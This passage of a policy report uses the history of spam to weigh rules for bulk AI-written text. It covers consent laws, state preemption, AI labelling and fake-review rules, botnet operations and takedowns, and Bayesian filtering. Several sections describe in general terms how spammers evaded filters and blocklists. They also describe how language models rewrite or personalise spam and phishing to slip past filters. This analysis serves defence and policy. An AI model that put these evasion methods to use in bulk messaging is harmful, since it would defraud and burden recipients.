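The European Union, Australia and Canada chose opt-in. A 2002 EU directive requires consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual, except when a company offers its own customers similar products. Member states decide how far to protect business addresses. Australia's Spam Act dates from 2003, and Canada's law took effect in July 2014. Under both laws, one unsolicited advertisement can be an offence, so an enforcer does not have to prove that the sender wrote to anyone else.

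The three systems treat the hospice's winter appeal differently. Australia exempts registered charities from the consent requirement, and Canada exempts their fundraising. The EU's exception for existing customers covers sales, not donations. Britain kept that rule after leaving the EU, and Parliament did not pass a law extending the exception to charities until 2025.

Opt-in laws also seem to work mainly on companies that regulators can find. Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, paid a A$7.5 million penalty in 2024 after sending more than 170 million messages that broke the unsubscribe rules. In Canada, the vendor Cloudmark reported that in the months after the law took effect, spam sent from the country fell by 37% and Canadians received 29% less email of all kinds. The drop in all email suggests that ordinary marketers cut back, but neither figure shows that criminals elsewhere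 sent less. Europeans still needed spam filters after their governments adopted opt-in.

Senders of the AI pitches would exploit an exception in the Canadian and Australian laws. Both laws let a sender infer consent from a published work address if the message is relevant to the person's job and the address does not appear with a request for no advertising. The exception made sense when checking relevance took effort, since a caterer could write to an office manager but would not research 50,000 of them. A language model can find each address, read about the person's job and write a pitch that fits it. Lawmakers who want to keep the exception could limit how many strangers a sender may contact under it each week.

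### Could Congress have passed a stronger law?

Rebecca Coyne argues in Issues in Science and Technology that spam was governable and that Congress chose a weak law. Congress had already banned unsolicited fax advertisements in 1991, which gave it a model for a stronger one. Courts upheld that ban because the government had good reason to stop advertisers from shifting their costs to consumers. CAN-SPAM instead permitted unsolicited email advertising as long as senders included an opt-out. Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce the law and denied recipients the right to sue.

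Coyne also complains that Congress gave up a chance to learn when it stopped the states from experimenting, though she doesn't claim that any state would have ended spam. She cites the legal scholar Roger Allan Ford, who wrote in 2005 that preemption had kept states from finding out which measures were effective and cheap. The Direct Marketing Association, a trade body for advertisers, had warned that strict rules could "strangle electronic commerce at birth".

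One reply is that a stronger American law could not have reached senders abroad. AOL reported a 10% rise in spam from overseas after the Act, and in 2005 the FTC asked Congress for more power to pursue foreign operations. But 46% of the messages that Kigerl's first study could trace to a country came from American addresses, which makes it hard to dismiss spam as a wholly foreign problem. The figure doesn't establish where the spammers lived, because many of those messages may have come from home computers that foreigners had hijacked.

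Another reply is that email belongs to a single national market. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the Act's main sponsors, said that a "state-by-state patchwork of rules makes no sense" for a medium that crosses state borders so freely. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so a careful sender would have had to follow the strictest state's law everywhere. That is a good reason for one national rule, but Congress could have adopted California's opt-in rule nationally.

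Free speech protections are a more serious obstacle to some of what Coyne wants. American courts protect advertising less than political speech, and the fax ban suggests that an opt-in rule for commercial email could have survived a constitutional challenge. Coyne also criticises the Act for leaving out political messages, but Virginia's experience shows the risk of including them. A judge there sentenced a spammer, Jeremy Jaynes, to nine years in prison for sending bulk mail with false routing information. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law also prohibited anonymous political and religious mail.

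A national opt-in law would probably have reduced advertising from identifiable companies, as Canada's seems to have done. It would have done less about criminals, who were already ignoring the weaker rules. Given Kigerl's findings, funding more prosecutions looks more promising against them. Private lawsuits might have added some pressure, but people sue defendants who can pay. For example, federal law did not preempt Washington State's law against misleading subject lines, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court let shoppers use it against Old Navy, a clothing chain, over emails that allegedly exaggerated how soon a sale would end.

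### State AI laws and preemption

Coyne thinks Congress and the White House are repeating the mistake with AI. State legislatures are trying different rules. Technology companies and President Trump object to this "patchwork" in much the same terms as the email advertisers did. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but Congress dropped it from a budget bill in 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported another attempt that November.

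In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that Act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the challenges to the original.

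None of this has the force of a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main attempts at preemption over the past year had come from the executive branch. Several bills have been in preparation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on another bill, which would override state laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

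Trahan now wants the House bill to preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one. CAN-SPAM overrode stricter state consent rules. Democrats take control of the House in January, which may help Trahan. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

The argument over whether federal law should override state law has changed little since 2003. At a debate on 1 December, covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" and objected to freezing their laws for three years. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of strict states. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

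The House bill would probably not stop a state from regulating bulk AI text. It covers what AI developers must disclose about risks, whom they must let audit them and which incidents they must report, and it preserves state rules for people who use AI. CAN-SPAM is the bigger obstacle because it bars states from regulating commercial email unless the rule targets deception. A state could not, for example, limit unsolicited AI sales emails to 100 strangers a week. It would have more freedom to regulate AI-written reviews or comments on websites.

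### From "ADV" to AI labels

Spammers had a reason to leave out the "ADV" label because it made their messages easy to filter. Only 2% of the 1,000 spam messages in a sample the FTC examined in 2003 had the label, although many states required it. In 2005, the FTC advised Congress against a national labelling requirement. A filter that removed labelled mail would have blocked the advertisers who obeyed and let unlabelled spam through.

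Newer laws require labels on AI output and place much of the duty on the model's supplier. This avoids part of the "ADV" problem, because OpenAI or Google can add a mark without the sender's cooperation.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU planned to give systems already on the market extra time to add marks. It requires AI providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, which should cover the retired engineer's letter. Publishers must also tell readers when AI wrote a text about a matter of public interest, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That duty would not normally apply to a sales pitch. The pitch's text should still contain a mark, but the mark would help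 the recipient only if a mail program checked for it.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same date, after the legislature postponed it by seven months. It requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It doesn't cover text. An older California law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. That law applies to public websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover email.

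China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. Providers must add a visible label to generated text and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers about confirmed or suspected AI content. A user can ask a provider for unlabelled output but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a bulk sender who breaks the rule.

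| Rule | Covers text? | Likely to comply | Unlikely to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| State "ADV" laws, until the end of 2003 | Yes, in advertising email | Some honest advertisers | Nearly all spammers |
| EU, from August 2026 | Yes | Large AI providers and established publishers | Senders who remove marks or run unmarked open-weight models |
| California, from August 2026 | No | Large providers of image, video and audio tools | Small or anonymous toolmakers |
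| China, from September 2025 | Yes | Domestic AI companies and platforms | Senders who strip labels or use foreign models |

A file's hidden label doesn't carry over when someone copies the plain text into an email, and a mark in the wording itself may not survive rewriting. Labels could also recreate the old incentive. If mail filters start treating an AI mark as evidence of spam, a weather service will have reason to avoid models that mark their text, even though its subscribers asked for the forecasts.

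### Fake reviews

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, in force since 21 October 2024, is a better fit for bulk AI text because it bans false reviews, whoever or whatever writes them. A business may not write, buy or sell reviews attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product. A shopkeeper who orders 300 fake five-star reviews of a kettle breaks the rule whether a language model or a group of students writes them. Someone who bought the kettle can use a chatbot to polish an honest review.

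The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation, so 300 reviews could in theory cost the shopkeeper over $15 million. To obtain a penalty, the FTC must show that the business knew or should have known that the reviews were fake. Well-known brands and large retailers will mostly comply because they have money and a reputation to lose. A review seller who takes orders from another country through a messaging app has little to fear from the FTC, just as foreign spammers had little to fear in 2005, but the FTC can pursue the American shops that buy the reviews.

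The FTC has been less willing to pursue the companies that make the writing tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a tool that produced detailed reviews from very little input, which some subscribers had used to generate tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the tool, but in December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled the order, saying it placed an undue burden on AI innovation. A toolmaker that advertises fake reviews could still face enforcement, but one that sells a general writing tool probably faces little risk.

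## Planning for evasion

Spammers changed how they sent mail whenever a defence made the old method too difficult. They started with their own servers, moved to other people's servers in about 1997, and were using hijacked home computers by the end of 2003. Each move also changed who suffered from the spam.

### From spammers' own servers to hijacked computers

Cyber Promotions, the company that CompuServe sued, at first used its own mail servers and relied on an internet provider that was unwilling to disconnect it. Administrators around the world then blocked its addresses. Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013) describes how the company switched to other companies' open relays, which are mail servers that forward mail from anyone. Most mail servers were open relays at the time because equipment failures were more common than abuse, and an open relay let people send mail when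 their own server was down.

Switching to new relays required little from Cyber Promotions beyond the effort of finding them, since their owners supplied the machines and connections. The company sent many thousands of messages through each server. This often left the owner unable to send or receive any mail, and administrators spent hours cleaning up.

Two defences closed this route. Blocklist operators listed open relays, so other servers soon refused even ordinary mail from a relay that had carried spam. Unlike Peacefire, which had no control over Media3's other customers, the relay's owner could fix the problem by securing the server and asking to be removed from the list. Software makers also changed their default settings so that a new mail server forwarded outgoing mail only for its own users. The number of active open relays levelled off at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002 and then fell,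 and by 2006 they no longer mattered much to spammers. In 2013 Spamhaus was still seeing at least 10 to 20 newly abused relays a day, mostly because of badly configured security equipment.

Spammers moved on to open proxies. A proxy passes on internet connections for other computers, normally those of one organisation, so a receiving server sees the proxy's address instead of the sender's. An open proxy does this for anyone. The slides for the talk *open proxy problem* name several bulk-mail programs whose makers advertised that they could send through proxies, so a spammer needed only to buy the right software. The speaker once tested a commercial proxy that had no access controls. Its maker dismissed the complaint, saying customers would always put the product behind a firewall, but not all of them did. The owners of open proxies suffered much the same harm as the owners of open relays.

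Virus writers then began creating open proxies on other people's computers. Datamation reported in 2004 that many of them had switched from writing viruses for notoriety to writing them for money. Experts estimated that one worm, MyDoom-A, had left open proxies on 500,000 to 1 million machines. In November 2003, a mail company's postmaster, srs (2003), had already attributed a recent rise in spam mostly to infected Windows computers on home broadband. That was a rough estimate based on server logs and information from friends at small Indian internet providers.

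These infected machines formed botnets, sets of hijacked computers that take orders from one operator. Botnets cost spammers more than open relays had, because someone had to write the malware, spread it and keep replacing machines that owners repaired. The sender also risked prison. Much of the harm now fell on the computers' owners, who usually didn't know their machines were sending spam.

Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues write in *On the Spam Campaign Trail* that blocklists forced spammers to develop botnets. The timing fits, but home broadband had also given spammers a large new supply of badly protected computers with fast connections. Spammers might have used these computers even if every mail relay had stayed open.

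Some internet providers responded by blocking their customers' computers from connecting directly to other companies' mail servers. Most home users never noticed, because their mail programs already sent everything through the provider's own server. According to InternetNews' *Experts Clarify ISP Spam Threat*, spammers who controlled customers' machines at EarthLink, an American provider, switched to sending through EarthLink's servers. This got around the block, but it let EarthLink see which customers had infected machines and help them remove the virus.

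### How the Storm botnet worked

Storm appeared in 2006 and was one of the largest sources of spam by 2007. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, in *Spamcraft*, describe four layers: the operators' master servers, a set of proxies at hosting companies, infected computers that acted as go-betweens, and the infected "workers" that sent the mail. A worker's routine went like this:

1. It used a peer-to-peer network, in which computers find each other without a central directory, to locate a go-between.
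2. It requested work. The go-between forwarded the request through the hosted proxies to the master servers.
3. It received message templates, lists of words and phrases to fill the gaps in them, and about 1,000 email addresses.
4. It composed and sent one message to each address, then reported which deliveries had failed.
5. It searched its owner's hard disk for more email addresses and sent those back too.

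The layers hid the master servers, since the owner of a worker computer could see only the address of another infected computer. The templates varied the messages. With 1,000 names, 50 subject lines and 100 web links, one template can produce 5 million different messages, all carrying much the same advertisement. Kreibich and colleagues write that spammers adopted this variation because statistical filters had learned to recognise repeated text.

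A worker computer tried to send an average of 152 messages a minute. It usually stopped in under four hours and didn't resume until its owner restarted it. That comes to roughly 35,000 attempts per session, of which mail servers accepted only about one in six.

Storm's operators had to send their templates and address lists to tens of thousands of strangers' computers, which made the system easy to spy on. The researchers ran infected machines in a controlled environment, posed as part of the botnet, and recorded the instructions. Over about a year they identified 94 types of campaign, including drug advertisements, stock scams and an appeal to found a new Ukrainian political party. Nearly half of them used a single template.

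The drug advertisers worked hardest at evasion. They used 557 web domains, which appeared on a blocklist an average of 18 minutes after first use. They still kept each domain for an average of 5.6 days, presumably because many mail companies didn't check that blocklist. The Storm botnet stopped operating on 21 September 2008, when its hosted servers went offline.

### The organisation of the trade

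By 2010 a spammer could rent most of what a campaign needed. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, in *The Underground Economy of Spam*, examined 16 servers belonging to another botnet, Cutwail, which hosting companies had let them access. They also obtained a copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum where 1,929 members traded services. The work was divided roughly as follows:

- Malware distributors infected computers and sold access to them. A thousand machines cost about $13 in Asia, $35 in Europe and $125 in the United States.
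- Botnet operators turned those machines into a sending service. A botnet that could send 100 million emails a day rented for $10,000 a month.
- Affiliates ran the advertising campaigns. They rented botnets and bought address lists, at $25 to $50 per million addresses, in return for a commission on sales.
- Shops sold the goods and took the payments. SpamIt, a programme for online pharmacies, paid affiliates 40%.

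At those prices, an affiliate who earned $40 on a $100 order would need 250 orders a month to cover the botnet's rent, or one order for every 12 million messages.

Cutwail's customers got a web interface, an instruction manual and technical support. They could test each message against SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, and adjust the message until it passed. Blocklists were harder to evade. Within three hours of coming online, 46% of Cutwail's machines were on at least one blocklist, and about 90% were within 18 hours, so the operators had to keep buying new machines. The researchers still estimated the operators' profit at $1.7 million to $4.2 million in just over a year.

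This specialisation made the trade harder to disrupt. An affiliate who lost a botnet could rent another, and a botnet operator who lost machines could buy more.

### Takedowns as experiments

A takedown disconnects or seizes the servers, domains or accounts that an abuser depends on. Researchers can treat it as a rough experiment because it happens on a known date, which lets them compare spam before and after. But they can't observe how much spam there would have been without the takedown.

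McColo was a California hosting company whose customers included the operators of several large botnets. On 11 November 2008, after the Washington Post presented evidence against it, McColo's two network suppliers disconnected it, and six botnets lost their control servers. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* notes that reports of the resulting fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus itself saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts.

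Spamhaus thought the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had refused most of it. Suppose a mail company receives 100 spam messages an hour, 80 of them from botnets, and its blocklist stops 75 of those 80. If a takedown removes three-quarters of the botnet spam, total spam falls by 60%. But the spam that gets past the blocklist, which is all the company's customers see, falls only from 25 messages to about 21, or 15%.

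In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) asked whether the lost spam had already been easy to block. He studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some of them, the provider rejected mail to nonexistent addresses. This check stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before McColo's disconnection and about 50,000 a day afterward. Mail the provider refused because of blocklists also fell by more than spam as a whole.

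Those results suggest that the answer is yes, but the provider's overall figures are less clear. Before the disconnection, lightweight checks of this kind caught between 32% and 56% of all spam, depending on the day. Afterwards they caught a steady 43% or so. The big daily surges that disappeared had been mostly easy to block, but the harder spam fell too. Clayton had less than two weeks of data from after the disconnection, and from only one provider.

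Spam began to rise again after two weeks. Google's figures showed it back at its old level in the second half of March 2009, four months after McColo was disconnected (Martin, 2009, *Spam levels recover*). Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets and running some of them below capacity to avoid attention. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) found that 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction, but the number of known sources was still growing.

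The botnet Rustock lasted until March 2011, when Microsoft and US law enforcement seized its control servers. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels take a nose dive as Rustock apparently taken down* (2011) put its size at 815,000 computers and its average output in 2010 at 44 billion messages a day. Rustock had gone silent in December 2010 but returned in January.

Estimates of the immediate effect again varied. Nisbet (2011), an analyst at the security company Symantec, reported that spam fell 12% overnight. ITPro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* cites a Symantec figure of a 40% fall from a week earlier. But Silicon UK reported that total spam for March fell by only about 2%, because other botnets sent more. The takedown came halfway through the month, so a lasting 40% drop should have reduced the monthly total by much more.

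Over a longer period, Rustock's removal looks more successful. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports that the number of infected computers fell from 1.6 million in March to about 700,000 in June. According to CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012), the security company Commtouch counted 150 billion spam messages a day just before the takedown and 94 billion a year later. But Commtouch attributed only 30 billion of the 150 billion to Rustock, and spam had been declining since May 2010.

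The best comparison of takedowns is in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues. They used ten years of data from a spam trap, a set of addresses that nobody uses for real mail. For each of 260 internet providers, they counted the computers that sent spam to the trap, relative to the provider's number of customers. They then estimated how far 12 takedowns shifted these rates from the levels expected from earlier weeks. The table shows their estimates for three takedowns alongside the figures for volume.

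| Takedown | Volume of spam | Computers sending spam, first week | Computers sending spam, after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Down about 60%, back to its old level in four months | Down 17% | Up 45% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Down 40% in a week, and 37% lower a year later | Down 20% | Down 14% |
| Virut, January 2013 | No comparable figure | Down 22% | Up 114% |

Six weeks after McColo was disconnected, more computers were sending spam, but the volume of spam was still low. Google's researchers suspected that spammers had infected more machines and were sending less from each, which would explain both measurements.

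Six of the 12 takedowns reduced the number of sending computers in the first week, and only three still showed a reduction after six weeks. Even the Rustock takedown's lasting effect is uncertain, because the authorities disrupted another botnet, Coreflood, four weeks later, and the combined estimate for the two is a 14% rise. Edwards and colleagues conclude that other measures probably did more to reduce spam in the long run. They suggest that better filters contributed to a decline that began in December 2010, and they link a further decline from June 2012 to stricter requirements Visa had imposed on merchants some months earlier.

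More recent takedowns have had similarly mixed results. In May 2024 an international police operation called Endgame seized more than 100 botnet servers and blocked more than 2,000 domains, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2025*. Spamhaus counted 14,248 botnet control servers in the first half of 2024 and 13,720 in the second. Endgame carried out another round of takedowns in May 2025, but the count rose to 21,425 by the second half of that year before falling to 14,952 in the first half of 2026. These servers control many kinds of malware, so the counts are weak evidence about spam.

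*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes how another criminal trade, services that flood a website with traffic for a fee, recovered from two waves of police action. The two largest services survived both waves, and small new ones replaced those the police had closed.

### How much spam is left, and who sends it

Security companies disagree widely about how much email is spam. Kaspersky (2026) puts the share at 45% for 2025, while Barracuda found in January 2026 that one message in three was malicious or unwanted. CIO Influence reported that VIPRE classified 92% of the mail it processed in early 2025 as spam. Each company sees only its own customers' mail, and some probably count messages that others reject before counting. Kaspersky's figure is about half the 89% that Symantec reported for 2010.

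Total message volume is even harder to track over time. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) cites Symantec's estimate that spam fell from a peak of 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion by 2012. The lower figure is about 33 billion a day, roughly a third of what Commtouch counted early that year. Because the estimates for 2012 differ so much, the present estimate of 160 billion a day doesn't show that spam has grown since then.

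Botnets sent 88% of spam in 2010, according to the Symantec report that Stone-Gross and colleagues cite. No recent source gives a comparable figure, but much of today's spam comes through legitimate services. SecurityBrief UK's *VIPRE report says attackers shift to trusted services* (2026) describes an analysis of 1.8 billion emails from the first quarter. Commercial advertising made up 46% of the spam. Of that advertising, 33% came from hijacked accounts and 32% from free email services.

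Spammers also use companies such as SendGrid and Amazon SES, which send newsletters and receipts for businesses. They either sign up under false pretences or take over a customer's account, according to Electronic Health Reporter's *Cybercriminals deploy creative laser focused tactics to bypass traditional email defenses*. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports that 68% of the spam in its latest test of spam filters came from addresses in the United States. In 2010, most of Cutwail's machines were elsewhere, with 38% in India alone. The change is consistent with spammers having moved from hijacked home computers to American mail and hosting companies.

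This shift began soon after the large takedowns. In July 2011 eWeek's *Cyber-Criminals Shift to Compromised Web Mail Accounts for Spam Delivery* described criminals who stole passwords for Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail accounts and sent spam to the owners' contacts. Blocklists do little to stop mail from these providers. John Levine, an email expert, believes that spammers now buy kits with instructions for opening accounts there. In August 2025 he wrote that most of the spam that reached his inbox was sales mail to businesses from throwaway accounts at the three biggest mail providers (Levine 2025, *what kind of spam, was Worsening google service reputation and abuse*).

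Spammers no longer need botnets to reach inboxes, so rules on bulk AI text should not assume that large-scale abuse will involve hijacked computers. Botnets may still send a lot of the spam that mail servers refuse, and their operators can use infected computers to steal account passwords.

### Which moves carry over to AI text

Botnets gave spammers fresh network addresses, which a language model can't supply. AkiraBot's operator had to pay a separate service to disguise the program's traffic. Anyone who sends AI text by email still needs accounts, domains and lists of recipients. Defences that restrict access to these resources work whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

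Spammers used templates to vary their wording, and models can vary it much more effectively. Kreibich and colleagues could sort Storm's messages into campaigns by finding phrases that stayed the same, but a model can change every phrase. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that filters built on fixed features, such as keywords and sender reputation, do significantly worse once a model has rephrased a message. Rephrasing doesn't change who sent the message, so it should mainly weaken checks on wording. The sender also has to give readers a way to respond, such as a link or a phone number, which a filter can still recognise.

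Generating different text for each message was still expensive by spammers' standards in 2024. If AkiraBot's text cost about $100 for 420,000 messages, the rate was about $240 per million. A Cutwail customer who used the full capacity of a rented botnet had paid about $3 per million for delivery. A spammer sending 100 million messages a day would have spent less by having a model write a few thousand templates and using ordinary software to fill in the names.

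The price matters much less to someone who writes to a small, chosen group. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write more than 600 different scam emails to British members of Parliament, for a fraction of a cent each. In 2012, CircleID reported a move towards smaller, more targeted campaigns, well before language models made them cheap. It also described "snowshoe" spammers, who sent fewer messages to escape detection.

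A large campaign can look small to everyone who receives it. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated fraud that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That is fewer than two per organisation on average, so a limit on what each organisation receives from one sender would have stopped almost none of it. Only a company that handled mail for many of those organisations could have seen how large the campaign was.

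### What each kind of rule should expect

The table applies these precedents to the main kinds of rule on bulk AI text. The entries are predictions, some much better supported than others.

| Rule | Likely evasion | Closest precedent in spam | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers ban abusive accounts | Other providers, resold or stolen access, open-weight models | Affiliates renting another botnet | Customers whose access someone steals |
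| A limit on messages per sender | Many accounts that each stay below it | Snowshoe spam | Honest new senders, who face stricter checks |
| A ban on sending identical text in bulk | A new version for each recipient | Storm's templates | People who send honest form letters |
| Compulsory AI labels | Unmarked models, or rewriting that removes the mark | Advertisers who left out "ADV" | Senders who label their text and get filtered |
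| Identity checks on heavy users | Borrowed or hijacked accounts | Stolen webmail passwords | The accounts' real owners |
| Consent before the first message | False claims of consent, senders who can't be traced | Spam from abroad after opt-in laws | Honest senders with poor records |

The prediction about identical text is the safest, because AkiraBot already sent a different message to every website. Per-sender limits are also likely to fail against people who can open accounts cheaply. Identity checks may work better, since a hijacked account costs more than a free one and its owner may notice the misuse. But they shift the harm to that owner, so a rule-maker who introduces them should also plan how victims will recover their accounts.

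A rule that senders can evade may still be useful if evasion is expensive or easy to detect. EarthLink's block led spammers to use servers where the company could identify the infected machines. A limit on how much a sales tool may send in total could work similarly if it drove heavy users to request large amounts of text directly from their AI provider, where their volume would stand out. It would work less well if they moved to open-weight models on their own computers.

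The takedowns also suggest how to check whether a rule works. The McColo figures depended on whether companies counted messages before or after filtering, and the improvement was gone in four months. A regulator should therefore decide what to count before the rule takes effect and keep counting for at least six months. It should also count what recipients get from every source, because an AI provider that bans a sales tool and measures only its own customers' output will record a fall even if all of the tool's users have moved to a rival.

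## Filtering messages and authenticating senders

A mail server can filter messages by wording or sender. Early content filters relied on spammers' narrow vocabulary, which a language model can easily avoid. Sender authentication checks whether the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) authorised a message sent from that domain. This check does not depend on the wording, but any spammer who owns a domain can pass it.

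### Scoring the words

A naive Bayes filter learns from two collections of mail that someone has already sorted, one of spam and one of wanted messages. It counts how many messages in each collection contain a given word, then uses the counts to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, used this formula, written out here in full:

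P(spam | words) = S / (S + W)

S = P(spam) × P(word 1 | spam) × P(word 2 | spam) × …

W = P(wanted) × P(word 1 | wanted) × P(word 2 | wanted) × …

P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(word 1 | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the first word. The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the probabilities as if words occurred independently, although a message that contains "money" is more likely to also contain "back". The resulting probabilities are often too close to 0 or 1, but the method still separates most spam from most wanted mail.

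The programmer Paul Graham popularised a simpler version in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). His filter gave each word a spam probability p, based on his own mail. If spam and wanted mail are equally common, the formula reduces to multiplying the words' odds, p / (1 − p). Suppose he had received this message: "Sorry to trouble you, Madam. Very valuable investment." Graham published probabilities for five of these words, and the calculation treats the other three as neutral.

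| Word | Spam probability in Graham's mail | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| sorry | 0.082 | 0.090 |
| madam | 0.99 | 99 |
| very | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| valuable | 0.823 | 4.67 |
| investment | 0.857 | 5.98 |

The odds multiply to about 43 to 1, a probability of 43/44, or 97.7%. Graham's filter treated anything above 90% as spam. The message crosses that threshold because it contains "madam," which never appeared in his legitimate mail.

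If the sender had written "Paul" instead of "Madam", the score would have fallen to 1.2% and the message would have gotten through, because the recipient's name had a spam probability of only 0.027.

Graham thought a filter trained on one person's mail would be especially hard to beat. "Lisp", a programming language, came up often in the mail he wanted and never in spam, so it worked as "a kind of password". One spam got past his filter because it happened to mention several programming languages and the names of Graham and a friend. A sales tool can now include such details on purpose by having a model read the recipient's website first.

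He also expected filters to force spammers into bland messages that fewer people would answer. Personalisation weakens this trade-off between passing filters and getting responses. In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that scam emails a language model had personalised got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones.

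### What a false positive costs

A false positive is a wanted message that a filter treats as spam. If a filter catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of wanted mail, the share of flagged messages that are false positives depends heavily on how much of the mail is spam.

| Share of mail that is spam | Spam caught | Wanted messages flagged | Wanted share of flagged mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 445,500 | 5,500 | 1.2% |
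| 5% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |

The first row resembles email as a whole, based on Kaspersky's estimate for 2025. The second could describe the mail that remains after blocklists have rejected most of the spam. The third is closer to a search for something rare, such as fraud aimed at a company's finance director, and almost every alarm in that row is false.

Even in the first row, the filter blocks more wanted messages (5,500) than it lets spam through (4,500). Graham considered losing a wanted message about ten times as bad as getting a spam in the inbox. By that measure, false positives cause more than 90% of the harm. He also noticed that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking their spam folders.

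Sahami and colleagues discarded a message only if the filter estimated a probability above 99.9% that it was junk. That amounts to treating the loss of one legitimate message as 999 times as bad as one piece of junk in the inbox.

Published catch rates often leave out false positives, the legitimate messages a filter wrongly blocks. Kumaran (2023), who managed Gmail's security products, reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At that rate, up to 15 million a day could still get through. Kumaran gives no false-positive rate. The catch rate alone doesn't show how well a filter spares legitimate mail, since a filter that discarded every message would catch 100% of spam.

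### Evidence beyond the wording

Filters improved a great deal once they used more than the words in a message. Sahami and colleagues first tested a filter that used words alone. Judging by their percentages, it misfiled 5 of 76 legitimate messages and missed 10 of 175 junk messages. They then added about 35 telltale phrases and 20 other features, such as the type of domain the message came from, whether it arrived at night and how much of the subject line was punctuation. With these additions, the filter misfiled no legitimate messages and missed only 3 junk messages. The phrases had made little difference, so most of the gain came from the other features.

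A test with AI text supports the same conclusion. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite spam that SpamAssassin had caught. SpamAssassin is the free filter that Cutwail's customers also tested against. It let through 9.4% of the rewritten messages with their original headers and 73.7% with almost all the headers removed.

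The second figure rests on only 137 messages, and SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam without headers even before a model rewrote it. The spam was also nearly 20 years old. The exact rates therefore mean little today, but the gap between them suggests how much headers can still help a filter when a model has changed the text.

Modern filters depend mainly on three kinds of additional evidence:

- **Sender reputation.** A provider records how recipients have reacted to earlier mail from the same address or domain.
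- **Links.** The filter checks where a link leads and whether other spam has used it. This doesn't help with messages that only ask for a reply. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* puts such conversational attacks at 18% of the malicious email identified in 2025.
- **User reports.** When people press the "report spam" button, the provider learns that they did not want the message, which the text alone may not show.

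User reports matter most for honest but unwanted advertising. A caterer's pitch can be truthful, well written and free of suspicious links, and someone who had asked for a quote could welcome the same message. A filter cannot determine from the text alone whether the recipient asked for it.

Language models have the same difficulty when used as filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* tested two of them on 23,100 emails, most of which were AI-written variants of real ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook only 33 phishing emails for wanted mail, but recognised less than 29% of the spam. When it was also given the sender, links and attachment names, it mistook only 13 phishing emails for wanted mail, but recognised less than 25% of the spam. A careful reader can often spot fraud in the message itself, but many of the spam messages were ordinary marketing, which some people want.

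### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Email's original design let a sender claim any address. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) describes three later checks that make a sender's address harder to fake.

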